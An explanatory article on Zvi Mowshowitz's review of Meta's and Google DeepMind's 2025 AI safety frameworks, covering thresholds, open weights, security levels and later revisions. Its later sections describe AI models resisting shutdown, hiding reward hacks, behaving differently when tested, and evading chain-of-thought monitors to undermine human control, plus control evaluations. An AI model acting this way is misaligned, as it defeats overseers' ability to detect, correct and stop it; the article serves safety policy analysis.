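# Zvi Mowshowitz's appraisal of Meta's and Google DeepMind's AI safety frameworks of February 2025

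## The February 2025 post and the promise the two companies had made

*On the Meta and DeepMind Safety Frameworks* is a long blog post that Zvi Mowshowitz published on 7 February 2025. It reviews Meta's first Frontier AI Framework and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both released earlier that week. Meta owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, and Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory behind Google's Gemini models. Each company set out which dangerous abilities it would look for in its most advanced models and what it would do if it found them. Mowshowitz thought DeepMind's new version was a real improvement but still fell short. He thought Meta had come close to admitting that it had no framework at all.

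Mowshowitz writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, where he follows AI news more or less as it happens. *Pick Your Poison*, an interview with him on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduces him as the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle, with five or more long posts a week. The introduction to an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, credits him with "strong opinions about almost every aspect" of AI's progress. His February 2025 post appeared on the WordPress and Substack editions of the blog and on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. It is an opinion piece, often sarcastic, but it goes through both frameworks section by section.

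### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous AI capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) says the purpose is to keep the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, "to an acceptable level". Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The policies have different names, and Mowshowitz jokes that there must be a law against two companies using the same one. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which is why people often call any such document an RSP, and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework.

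The procedure is much the same under the different names. During training and again before release, the company tests whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. It compares the results with thresholds it wrote down beforehand. If the model has reached a threshold or is near one, the company has to apply mitigations. These are mainly security measures to stop outsiders from stealing the model and deployment measures, such as refusals and monitoring, to stop customers from misusing it. If the mitigations are not good enough, the company holds the model back or stops developing it.

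Frameworks differ in where they set thresholds, how firmly the company commits to a response, and how often it tests. According to Mowshowitz's comparison, in mid-2024 OpenAI planned to test at every twofold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods), Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A company that leaves a wide gap between tests is assuming that dangerous abilities grow smoothly with compute, so that none will appear suddenly between tests. Mowshowitz did not think anyone had good enough grounds for that assumption.

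### What the companies promised in Seoul

Meta and Google published their frameworks in February 2025 partly because of a promise they had made the year before. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen included Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and several firms from outside the United States, such as Mistral AI, Naver and Zhipu.ai. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them.

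The text, which an archive of AI policy documents reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is short and fairly specific about what a framework should contain. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also agreed to explain how it had chosen them and to give concrete examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. A closing note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The companies also had to describe what they would do when a model crossed a threshold, and to continue developing and deploying it only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government included that last promise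 in its press release.

The promise still left much open. Each company chose its own thresholds, which it could define by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. Companies were to take input on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but no outside body had to approve them. Two signatories could therefore keep the promise and still set very different thresholds. A company could also change its approach later if it published the change and its reasons.

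The deadline was firmer. Signatories were to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in Paris in February 2025. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* came out in September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks, and thirteen more companies had signalled that they would do so by the deadline. Meta published its framework about a week before the summit. DeepMind had met the bare requirement with version 1.0 and used the occasion to revise it. On the day Mowshowitz's post appeared, the UK government added more companies to the list of signatories on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

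Some of the companies that signed have not kept their promise. Six of the original sixteen are missing from METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published policies: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Unlike them, Meta kept its promise, and on time. Mowshowitz gives it some credit for this. Other people can argue with a policy once it is written down, even if it is a poor one.

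Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models, called the Seoul promise laudable but "only the first step", because the science of AI safety was still young. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), new legislation increasingly uses companies' safety frameworks to hold them to account and builds the frameworks into reporting requirements. Loose wording in a voluntary policy has little consequence for a company until a regulator starts checking whether the company has followed the policy.

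### Why nobody can take back open weights

Much of Mowshowitz's case against Meta rests on how the company released its models. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that result from training and determine how the model behaves. Google keeps Gemini's weights on its own servers, and customers send their requests there. Meta had released its Llama models with open weights, so anyone could download them and run the models on their own machines. Mowshowitz presumed that Meta would continue to do this.

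Suppose that six months after a model's release, somebody finds a way to get usable instructions for a nerve agent out of it. A company that hosts the model itself can block such requests, close the accounts involved, retrain the model or switch it off. If the weights are open, these measures won't affect the copies already on computers around the world, and the developer does not know who has them. Users can also train their copies further (fine-tuning) to remove the refusals that the developer put in, and build new software around the model that lets it use tools or carry out longer tasks (scaffolding).

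A safety test before release measures what people can do with the model using the tools available at the time. That may be enough for a hosted model, since the company can test again when better tools arrive and tighten access if the results are worse. With open weights, the company decides once, and that decision has to account for any tools built later. Mowshowitz's example is a model that could contribute to a catastrophe if some further obstacle were not in the way. A developer planning to publish the weights has to ask whether that obstacle will still be there in a few years.

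The Seoul commitments are poorly suited to models whose weights are published. The text in AGORA mentions changing how a system behaves and protecting "unreleased model weights" as examples of mitigations. Once the weights are published, they can no longer be protected, and users can undo much of the change in behavior.

Meta answered that openness makes models safer because outsiders can examine them. Mowshowitz grants that open release may have benefits that make up for its dangers, and that people learn more about a model once everyone can study it. But he argues that much of this learning consists of finding out whether something goes wrong, and by then the developer cannot act on it. The argument does not show that any particular open model is dangerous, since a weak model does no great harm even if its release is permanent. But because a release cannot be undone, a developer should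 want more evidence before it publishes, and Mowshowitz thought Meta required less than its competitors did.

### What Mowshowitz thinks a framework is for

Mowshowitz applies the same standard throughout the post, though he never formally lists his criteria. First, a framework should fix in advance which precautions a company will take and what it will not do, because at the moment of decision there will always be reasons to go ahead. The model was expensive, a competitor may be about to release something similar, and the danger is uncertain while the benefits are plain. He says outright that the right number of expected catastrophes is not zero and that companies have to make trade-offs, but he objects to leaving those decisions until the end. If a company will proceed whenever it sees enough upside, the public can't tell how it will behave, and the company hardly needs a document to promise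 that it will avoid what looks obviously stupid at the time.

A framework should therefore be hard to loosen. If a company can rewrite a threshold in the week its model crosses it, the threshold does not restrain the company. Mowshowitz wanted a set procedure for amendments, at least those that make the policy more permissive, and he found none in Meta's document. He held DeepMind to the same standard when it replaced a fixed testing schedule with a flexible one. He conceded that rigid rules will sometimes be foolish, but said people do not currently trust AI companies enough to do without them. He was asking for more than the companies had promised in Seoul, where they agreed only to publish and explain their changes.

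The last part of his standard, that the staff who apply a framework must want its purpose served, is harder to check. He thinks frameworks work only under this condition, because nobody has written one that would stop a company looking for ways around it. Every framework relies on somebody's judgement about whether a test was thorough or a safeguard adequate, and a person who wants the answer to be yes can usually reach it. In 2024 he wrote more bluntly that a framework a company follows in letter but not in spirit "is not worth much". One commenter on the Substack edition of Zvi's post doubted that the condition held at either company. The commenter thought the documents looked like the work of groups with little political power inside their firms, because leaders who really intended to slow down for safety would be lobbying for their competitors to adopt the same rules.

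Mowshowitz's standard raises the question of why a framework that works only among people of good will must also be rigid and hard to amend. The likeliest answer is that good will weakens under pressure. A written rule helps a well-meaning team resist the push to launch on schedule, even though it would not stop a cynical team. But the standard means that Mowshowitz is judging the companies as well as their texts. A reader who trusts Meta more than he does, or DeepMind less, could accept most of his observations and still rank the two differently.

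### His earlier review and his ranking

Mowshowitz had reviewed the first version of DeepMind's framework on 18 June 2024, in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (Zvi, 2024). He called the framework disappointing and agreed with an earlier critique by Zach Stein-Perlman, *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, which points out that the framework often uses the word "aim" but never "commit". Mowshowitz's main objections were that DeepMind had listed levels of mitigation without tying them to levels of danger, and that it had planned only for people misusing a model, not yet for a model acting against its developers.

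By the February 2025 review, DeepMind had an earlier framework to improve on, and Meta did not. Mowshowitz says near the start that he is "absolutely not giving Meta the benefit of the doubt", and when Meta's wording is vague he generally takes the reading that would let the company release its model. He is more patient with DeepMind. For instance, he accepts its admission that it does not yet know how to contain one future kind of risk, because he assumes it would halt if the risk arrived before it knew how. He is open about this difference in treatment, which is consistent with the weight he puts on intentions, but it makes his harsher claims about Meta worth checking against the company's own wording.

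He considered no company's framework sufficient, but thought OpenAI and Anthropic were farther along than the rest. DeepMind had improved and had a long way to go. Meta came last, though he wrote that it had "vastly improved" because it previously had no framework and now at least admitted as much. OpenAI's high rank is a little surprising, because in June 2024 he had asked why anyone should expect the company to honour what it had written after it broke a public promise to devote computing power to safety research. He seems to have ranked the documents on their contents and judged the companies' trustworthiness separately. He said he expected Meta to abide by the spirit of its framework, since he took that spirit to be not caring. He thought Anthropic had a huge edge over the others on trust.

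## How Meta's framework decides on release, and Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz ranked Meta last because he thought its framework left the company free to do as it liked. The framework's wording is stricter than that, since it sets three risk levels and promises that Meta will stop developing a model that reaches the highest one (Meta, 2025). The dispute is over how easily a dangerous model could stay below that level, and much of it is about what Meta meant by "uniquely enable".

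### How Meta tests a model

Meta's framework starts from six catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and works backwards to the abilities a model would need to cause them. Three involve computers: a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software, and widespread economic damage from scams. The other three involve chemical and biological weapons, from amateurs getting hold of known ones to experts designing new ones. For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are ways somebody could use a model to cause it, and gives examples of the "enabling capabilities" required.

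A risk must meet four criteria to get on the list. It must be plausible, which means that Meta can trace a path to the disaster and simulate at least one scenario along it. It must be catastrophic, with large and potentially irreversible harm. It must be "net new", which means that it can't be caused with existing tools at the scale, by the kind of attacker or for the cost that Meta describes. And it must be instantaneous or irremediable, which means that people either feel the harm at once or can't feasibly repair it.

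When Meta plans a new model, its staff first compare the model's expected abilities, uses and computing needs with those of existing models, including other companies', and choose a reference class of similar ones. This gives them an idea of what to expect during training and which tests to run. If they expect the model to go well beyond the current frontier, they also hold a threat modelling exercise, in which experts try to think of new ways it could cause a catastrophe.

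During training, Meta's staff test an early version of the model for the enabling capabilities. If these are too weak, training continues and staff keep monitoring the model. If the model has all of them to a sufficient standard, Meta tests whether somebody could carry out the threat scenario with it. Meta thinks current tests are not good enough to set a fixed passing score, so experts weigh the evidence and decide. They also judge uplift, which is how much the model improves somebody's ability to do a harmful task compared with the tools they already have. Meta then assigns the model to one of three levels.

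| Level | When a model reaches it | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | It would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Releases it, with mitigations that depend on the test results and the type of release |
| High | It gives significant uplift, but does not enable anyone to carry out a threat scenario | Withholds it until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | It would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts |

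In an appendix, Meta specifies that a model belongs at the critical level if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

### Barriers that may fall after release

Meta can lower a model's critical rating, because each threat scenario covers an essential part of the path to a disaster but not all of it. Suppose a model could coach a small group of amateurs through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Meta would pause development and look for any other barrier the group still faced, such as obtaining restricted materials. If it found one, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new threat scenario and run the tests again, and the model's rating could then drop to high. If it found no other barrier, Meta would not develop the model further until it had found adequate mitigations.

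This procedure is odd. Meta listed the laboratory work because it considered that step potentially sufficient for a catastrophe. To move the model down, Meta has to decide that the step was not sufficient after all, just after a model has proved able to do it.

This procedure prompted Mowshowitz to object that a barrier may fall after Meta has published the weights. He is right about the principle, but the move from critical to high only lets development resume. Meta would still have to bring the risk down to moderate before releasing the model. His objection applies more directly to the ordinary tests, in which Meta "may take into account" how hard it would be for an attacker to get computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. If such obstacles keep a model at moderate, Meta can publish the weights even when the obstacles are unlikely to last.

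He made a similar point about tools. Meta prepares the version it tests with the "tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised that Meta knows it has to test more than the bare model, but he also wanted it to allow for future tools and fine-tuning, which Meta did not promise to do in 2025. Meta could have left some room for better tools by requiring a model to stay well below the high level before publishing its weights, but it did not.

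### A scam model that a rival has already matched

Mowshowitz worried most about uniqueness. He thought Meta might cite a danger in a competitor's closed model to justify releasing a similar model openly. Meta's threat scenario for "pig butchering" shows how this could happen. In this fraud, the scammer wins a victim's trust over weeks and then talks them into a fake investment. A model meets the scenario if it can automate the whole scam, from grooming the victim to moving the money, for significantly less than the same services cost on the black market.

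Suppose hired scammers cost $1,000 per victim, and Meta's new model can do the work for $50, as can a rival's model that runs only on the rival's servers. Meta's model isn't critical, because the scams could occur without it. Whether it is high depends on the uplift. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has only existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". If the control group uses the rival's model, both groups pay $50 and the study finds no uplift. The new model is then moderate, and Meta can publish its weights. Once the weights are public, Meta can't ban scammers from using the model, whereas the rival can still ban them from its own.

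The framework allows this result but does not require it. The control group might have to use the rival's model as the public gets it, with its refusals and account bans. A scammer with an unrestricted copy of Meta's model would then do much better, and the study would find real uplift. Zach Stein-Perlman, whose criticism of DeepMind's first framework Mowshowitz had endorsed, noticed the same loophole in Meta's definition. He thought Meta could release a model if an existing one was similarly dangerous given how its developer had deployed it. Meta does not say how it would treat a rival's safeguards, and it does not have to run an uplift study.

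The "net new" criterion could also let Meta avoid its own restrictions. Once the rival's model can run the scams for $50, they are possible with existing tools, and Meta reserves the right to remove outcomes that no longer meet its criteria. The first company to release a dangerous model could therefore lower the standard for every company after it, even if the first company's safeguards worked well.

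### Whether making harm easier counts

Mowshowitz wrote that under Meta's rules "it doesn't matter how much easier you make something", because the harm has to be impossible otherwise. This misreads the text. The "net new" criterion mentions cost, scale and the type of attacker, so a harm can qualify because it has become cheaper or because less skilled people can now cause it. For example, criminals have run pig-butchering scams for years, but the scenario is on Meta's list because a model could make them much cheaper. The high risk level also depends on uplift, meaning how much easier a model makes a task.

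He partly noticed this. Later in the post, he saw a conflict between the uniqueness test and the high level, and asked which Meta meant. He thought the standard was reasonable if Meta meant what it said about significant uplift. His earlier claim holds only when another AI model already makes the harm equally easy, as in the scam example.

Aidan O'Gara drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same wording. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, he said he was very happy to see the framework and that it was a stronger commitment than he had expected from Meta. But he doubted there was any difference between high and critical risk. People can already make biological weapons, as the anthrax attacks showed. A model that makes any step cheaper lets somebody carry out an attack they could not otherwise afford, so it uniquely enables that attack and must be critical. By this reasoning, no model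 can be merely high risk if the harm is already possible.

On this reading, Meta's framework is much stricter than Mowshowitz thought. But O'Gara has to treat every possible budget as a separate scenario, while Meta describes particular ones. A model that writes convincing messages to victims but cannot move the money gives uplift without running the whole scam, so it can sensibly be rated high risk but not critical. Still, his argument shows how loosely Meta wrote the test, since one careful reader, Mowshowitz, thought it far too weak and another, O'Gara, thought it possibly too strong.

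In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, found the word "uniquely" unclear. It asked whether a model still counts as uniquely enabling a threat if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same. Meta's appendix largely settles the question about other models as the critics feared. Most of Meta's biological scenarios specify the attacker's skill, so a model that lets amateurs do what experts already can should still count.

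The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model must have all of the enabling capabilities to exceed a threshold, so a model that helps with one important step might not exceed it. This fairly describes how Meta decides whether to test for the critical level. A model can still be rated high if it greatly improves performance on key tasks, but Meta has to notice this in its other tests.

Stein-Perlman found a different weakness in the critical level. Meta stops development only if it cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", and Meta proposes the context. Suppose a model can break into company networks. Meta probably cannot mitigate the risk if it plans to publish the weights. But if it proposes to keep the model on its own servers, behind filters so strict that the model is barely useful, it can say that the risk is manageable and continue development. Stein-Perlman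 thought this let Meta easily avoid ever triggering its promise to stop. He still expected Meta to withhold the weights of a dangerous model, and to make any version it hosted reasonably hard to misuse. This reading is more generous than Mowshowitz's, and the framework's text supports it fairly well, except when a rival's model is equally dangerous.

### The risks Meta left out

Meta's 2025 framework has no thresholds for nuclear or radiological weapons, for persuasion, or for AI systems that automate AI research. Mowshowitz took the last omission most seriously, because a model that can improve its successors could soon produce one with all the other dangerous abilities. Meta mentions automated research only as something that might strengthen the capabilities it does test for. He joked that if Llama 5 turned itself into Llama 6 and then Llama 7, Meta would consider this only when assessing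 the risk of a cyberattack.

The four criteria help explain the gaps. Persuasion might damage a society gradually, and gradual harm does not easily qualify as instantaneous or irremediable. It is hard to say in advance which disaster would follow from automated research, let alone simulate it. Meta said it wanted to concentrate on urgent risks rather than "theoretical" ones. Mowshowitz answered that some of the theoretical risks were the biggest dangers of all, and that most threats would be either too theoretical for Meta's list or so concrete that somebody could already carry them out by other means. He preferred DeepMind's decision to cover deceptive alignment, the risk of a model deliberately undermining human control, without first naming a particular catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy found it strange that Meta considered only misuse by people when experts expected AI agents to be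 a major trend that year.

Mowshowitz considered Meta's cybersecurity list a good-faith effort and its chemical and biological list adequate within its narrow limits. He liked that Meta's lowest risk level is "moderate", so the company never pretends a frontier model's risk is low. He also acknowledged that Meta had committed to stopping development if it could not meet its own guidelines. The Center for AI Policy called it refreshing that Meta, which had campaigned so hard for open models, admitted that some models may be too dangerous to release.

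### Llama 4 and the 2026 rewrite

Meta released Llama 4 with open weights on 5 April 2025, two months after the framework. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' policies, quotes Meta's model card, which describes the model and its testing. The card lists three "critical risk areas": chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and help with cyberattacks. Meta therefore looked at nuclear and radiological risks in practice, though its framework set no threshold for them. Mowshowitz was too harsh in saying that the company did not care about them.

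If the framework applied to Llama 4 at all, releasing the weights implies a moderate risk rating. Meta's definition of frontier AI covers models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and Llama 4 was a disappointment, so it was not much of a test for the framework. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Mowshowitz observed that it was "mid" or worse on just about every independent benchmark.

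Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document in April 2026 and addressed several of the objections. A model now reaches the high level if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means being a material factor in it. An outcome is now "net new" if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI, and the scam scenario compares costs with what is feasible without frontier AI. Meta's model in the example above would therefore be rated high, despite the rival's $50 model. But Meta kept the old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group uses existing AI models, and basing a rating on such a study would reopen the loophole.

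Meta's new framework weakens the wording of its promise to stop development more than the substance. In its list of changes, Meta says that the critical level went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The 2025 framework already let Meta resume development once it had identified adequate mitigations. Under the new one, Meta may continue developing a critical model only after it has put safeguards in place and validated that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A stop therefore remains possible, and the condition for ending it is stricter. But the new framework no longer states plainly that stopping is the normal response, and its table allows development if risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase Meta can interpret broadly.

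Other changes also bring the framework closer to what critics wanted. Meta has removed the procedure for downgrading a critical model by finding another barrier. A model can now be critical because of what might happen during development, for instance if somebody stole the weights, so Meta can no longer avoid that level just by proposing a narrow release. A new domain, loss of control, covers situations in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. It includes models that behave differently when they recognise a test, models that evade monitoring, and AI research that moves too fast for Meta's safety tests to keep up. Nuclear and radiological risks appear only as "emerging" ones, because Meta thinks the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the material. The framework still omits persuasion. Meta also still tests with the tools of the "current ecosystem",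 so Mowshowitz's objection about future tools applies to this version too.

Meta first used the new framework for Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risks high before safeguards, because it could not rule out that a public release would materially contribute to a threat scenario. It rated cybersecurity and loss of control risks moderate or lower. After adding refusals and monitoring, Meta rated the remaining risk moderate or lower in every domain and released the model. On one test of dangerous biology questions, the deployed system refused or answered safely 98% of the time, above the 80% that Meta had given as an example of an acceptable score.

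Muse Spark came much closer to the limit on a test of agentic misalignment, which looks for behaviour such as a model resisting its own shutdown. It scored 47.7%, against Meta's example limit of 50%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Fortune (2026) reported Muse Spark's launch on 8 April, one day after the date on the new framework, so Meta may well have known the score when it chose the limit. Mowshowitz wanted companies to set thresholds early to avoid this situation.

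The next version scored 1.1% on the same test but was better at hacking, solving 92.9% of the Cybench hacking challenges at the first attempt, up from 65.4%. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta kept the high rating for chemical and biological risks and could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity. Loss of control stayed at moderate or lower. Meta again judged that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower, and this time it offered the model to outside developers through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model.

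Meta could rely on refusals and monitoring because it hosted both models. When Meta plans to publish weights, the 2026 framework requires it to consider attackers who retrain the model, which addresses Mowshowitz's complaint about fine-tuning. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a fairly small model. It was Meta's first open-weights release since Llama 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Verdict reports that Meta assessed it for open release under the new framework. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) adds that Meta promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. That model is a much harder case because Muse Spark 1.1 had needed refusals and monitoring to bring its risk down to moderate. With open weights, Meta has to show that the risk stays moderate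 after users have removed these safeguards.

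## How DeepMind's version 2.0 sets thresholds and safeguards, and his verdict on it

Mowshowitz viewed DeepMind's framework more favorably than Meta's. Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, recommends how well a developer should guard such a model, and requires a review before release. He called the revision "definitely a step forward", but he thought Google had set the thresholds too high and the security too low.

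### From the first warning to release

Google builds the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capability levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set each CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Unlike Meta, Google does not consider whether the harm would be impossible without that particular model.

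Suppose Google is training a model that is becoming good at hacking. Its staff run "early warning evaluations", giving the model scaffolding and other aids so that the results also cover the systems people are likely to build with it. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, a score at which the model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. If the CCL corresponds to solving 90% of a set of hacking tasks, and models have been gaining 20 percentage points between rounds, the alert threshold would have to be 70% or lower.

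Once the model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and write a response plan. If the model is still far from it, the plan may just add more tests. Otherwise, the plan will usually include security and deployment mitigations. If the available mitigations may not be enough, the plan "may involve" pausing deployment or development.

A model that reaches a misuse CCL also needs a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the model's severe risks to an appropriate level. For the hacking model, the safety case might cover how often it refuses to help with an attack, how hard it is to trick, how quickly Google can ban an attacker, and how much damage an attacker could do if all these defenses failed. Staff test the safeguards and revise them along with the safety case. Google then makes the model generally available only if a corporate governance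 body decides the safety case is adequate. After release, staff keep looking for ways around the safeguards and update the safety case.

Mowshowitz liked that this process applies to every misuse CCL. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) had described four levels of deployment safeguards, from ordinary filters to complete prevention of access, and only the upper levels required a safety case or anything stronger. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that the company now thought all critical capabilities warranted the thorough process. Mowshowitz accepted the logic but would have kept the top level, prevention of access, as an explicit category. He also pointed out that the process barely specifies which safeguards a model needs, so Google has wide latitude as long as it can make its case to its own reviewers.

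### Five misuse levels and how well to guard them

Version 2.0 has five misuse CCLs. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning the use of AI to build better AI. Google recommends a security level for each.

| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
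| CBRN uplift 1 | Help an attacker with few resources enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties | SL 2 |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example by automating them | SL 2 |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Help with high-impact attacks, cutting the cost or resources needed at least tenfold | SL 2 |
| ML R&D uplift 1 | Substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | SL 3 |
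| ML R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost | SL 4 |

The security levels (SLs) come from a five-step scale by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that ranks defences by the attackers they can probably stop. SL 2 should stop most professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts, SL 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and SL 4 most routine operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its detailed list of measures.

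In a later version, Google gave examples of its own. SL 2 may include access controls, secure storage and the detection of suspicious activity. SL 3 adds measures to prevent anyone acting alone from accessing the weights, and SL 4 isolates the weights further and strengthens data centre security.

Mowshowitz thought these recommendations were much too weak. He wanted SL 2 for every model worth deploying, even a harmless one, and at least SL 3 for any model that reaches a CCL. He thought SL 4 was roughly right for a model that doubles the pace of AI progress, but not enough for one that fully automates AI research. Stein-Perlman also called the levels low.

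Google justifies SL 2 for weapons by arguing that the attackers a model would help most, those with few resources, are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and put them online, and an amateur would then only have to download them. Google warns that a leak "could be highly damaging", yet it bases the level on whether amateurs could steal the model themselves.

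For cyberattacks, Google argues that defenders may improve as models do, and that stricter security would slow innovation. Mowshowitz does not accept that better defences would reduce the need to protect a model's weights. His objection is strongest for the period just after a theft, when the thieves can already use the model but a hospital or water company may take months to fix its software.

He also noticed that version 1.0 had set a higher standard. Its lowest level of security above normal industry practice roughly matched RAND's third level. But DeepMind had not yet said which dangers called for which level, so version 1.0 never promised that much security for weapons or cyberattacks. Version 2.0 supplied this mapping, which he had found lacking in 2024. He gave Google credit for it, but the mapping starts at a lower level than he had hoped.

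In the comments on the Substack edition of the post, someone writing as a Google employee answered Mowshowitz's question about why Google would not have at least SL 2 for every model it deployed. "We totally are", the commenter wrote, adding that the company had practice in defending itself against state hackers but that "the next level up requires some work though." Mowshowitz replied that this was great to hear. The remark was informal, not a company statement, and addressed only the weaker of his two demands. If SL 3 still required work, Google was not yet at the level he wanted for a model that reaches any CCL.

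### A model that works against its developers

Mowshowitz was most pleased with the new section on deceptive alignment, which was unlike anything he had seen in another company's framework. Google does not say how likely a model is to deliberately undermine human control, but it sets two CCLs for "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out what would help it reach a goal.

A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when Google cannot rule out that its situational awareness and stealth would let it significantly undermine human control. Situational awareness means the model can work out where it is running and use what it learns, for example by noticing which of its actions are logged. Stealth means it can get around basic oversight. Google's safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and looks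 for signs of a plan against its developers.

Level 2 begins where that answer fails because the model can reason so well, or so covertly, that Google cannot detect the danger or rule it out even with a monitor reading the model's output. A better model may need to write down less of its reasoning, or it may write something innocent while pursuing another plan. Google lists only "future work" for this level.

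Google plans to rely on two safety cases, which make the distinction clearer. In the first, a developer argues that the model can't substantially undermine control. Google DeepMind researchers later made this kind of argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on tests of its stealth and situational awareness. Once that argument no longer works, the developer can argue that the monitor would catch a model that tried. Staff check this with a control evaluation, a red-teaming exercise that tests whether the safeguards would hold if the model tried to get past them. A model that is capable enough to be dangerous and can beat the monitor has, by definition, reached Level 2.

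Mowshowitz thought monitoring alone was a very temporary solution because models would soon outgrow it. Google DeepMind did not expect it to be enough in the long term either. He also worried that monitoring might teach a model to evade detection. Merely reading a model's reasoning does not change the model, but developers may be tempted to train it not to write whatever the monitor flags. In a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the share of its reward hacks (shortcuts to a good score) that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

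When Mowshowitz accepted "future work" as an answer for Level 2, he assumed a halt, but version 2.0 does not commit DeepMind to one. The only relevant provision is a general one, that a response plan "may involve" a pause. Under version 1.0, which was firmer, DeepMind "would" put deployment or development on hold if mitigations were not ready, or add other protocols to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. On this point, Stein-Perlman was right to complain that version 2.0 was "not very commitment-y".

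### His other complaints

Mowshowitz suspected that the new thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks were substantially higher than the old ones. The evidence is mixed. Version 1.0 had a separate CCL for helping an expert develop a new biological weapon, and version 2.0 does not, so a model that could help only well-equipped experts might no longer reach a threshold. But Google extended the domain beyond biology to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also broadened the first cyber level, because full automation is now only one example of how a model might cut the cost of an attack.

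The highest ML R&D level also became easier to reach. It used to require automating AI research at "a fraction of human labor costs", but now the cost only has to be competitive. Mowshowitz joked that the old version essentially meant "the singularity arrives next Tuesday", and he suspected that the new one would not leave much more time. He also preferred the new version of the lower level, which measures overall AI progress, to the old one, whose example was a threefold improvement in algorithms.

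He asked what Google was comparing costs with. If it compared each model with the best one already available, it might never notice a large change made in small steps. For example, if an attack costs $100,000 with the tools of 2024, three successive models might cut the cost to $40,000, $16,000 and $6,400. Each model cuts the cost by a factor of only two and a half, well short of tenfold, but together they cut it by a factor of more than fifteen.

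Google had answered this in a footnote. The tenfold reduction is relative to "2024 AI technology and tooling", so the third model would reach the CCL. For CBRN weapons, the baseline is using no generative AI. Mowshowitz's question still applies to the other cyber level, for which Google says only that the cost must fall "drastically" and names no baseline.

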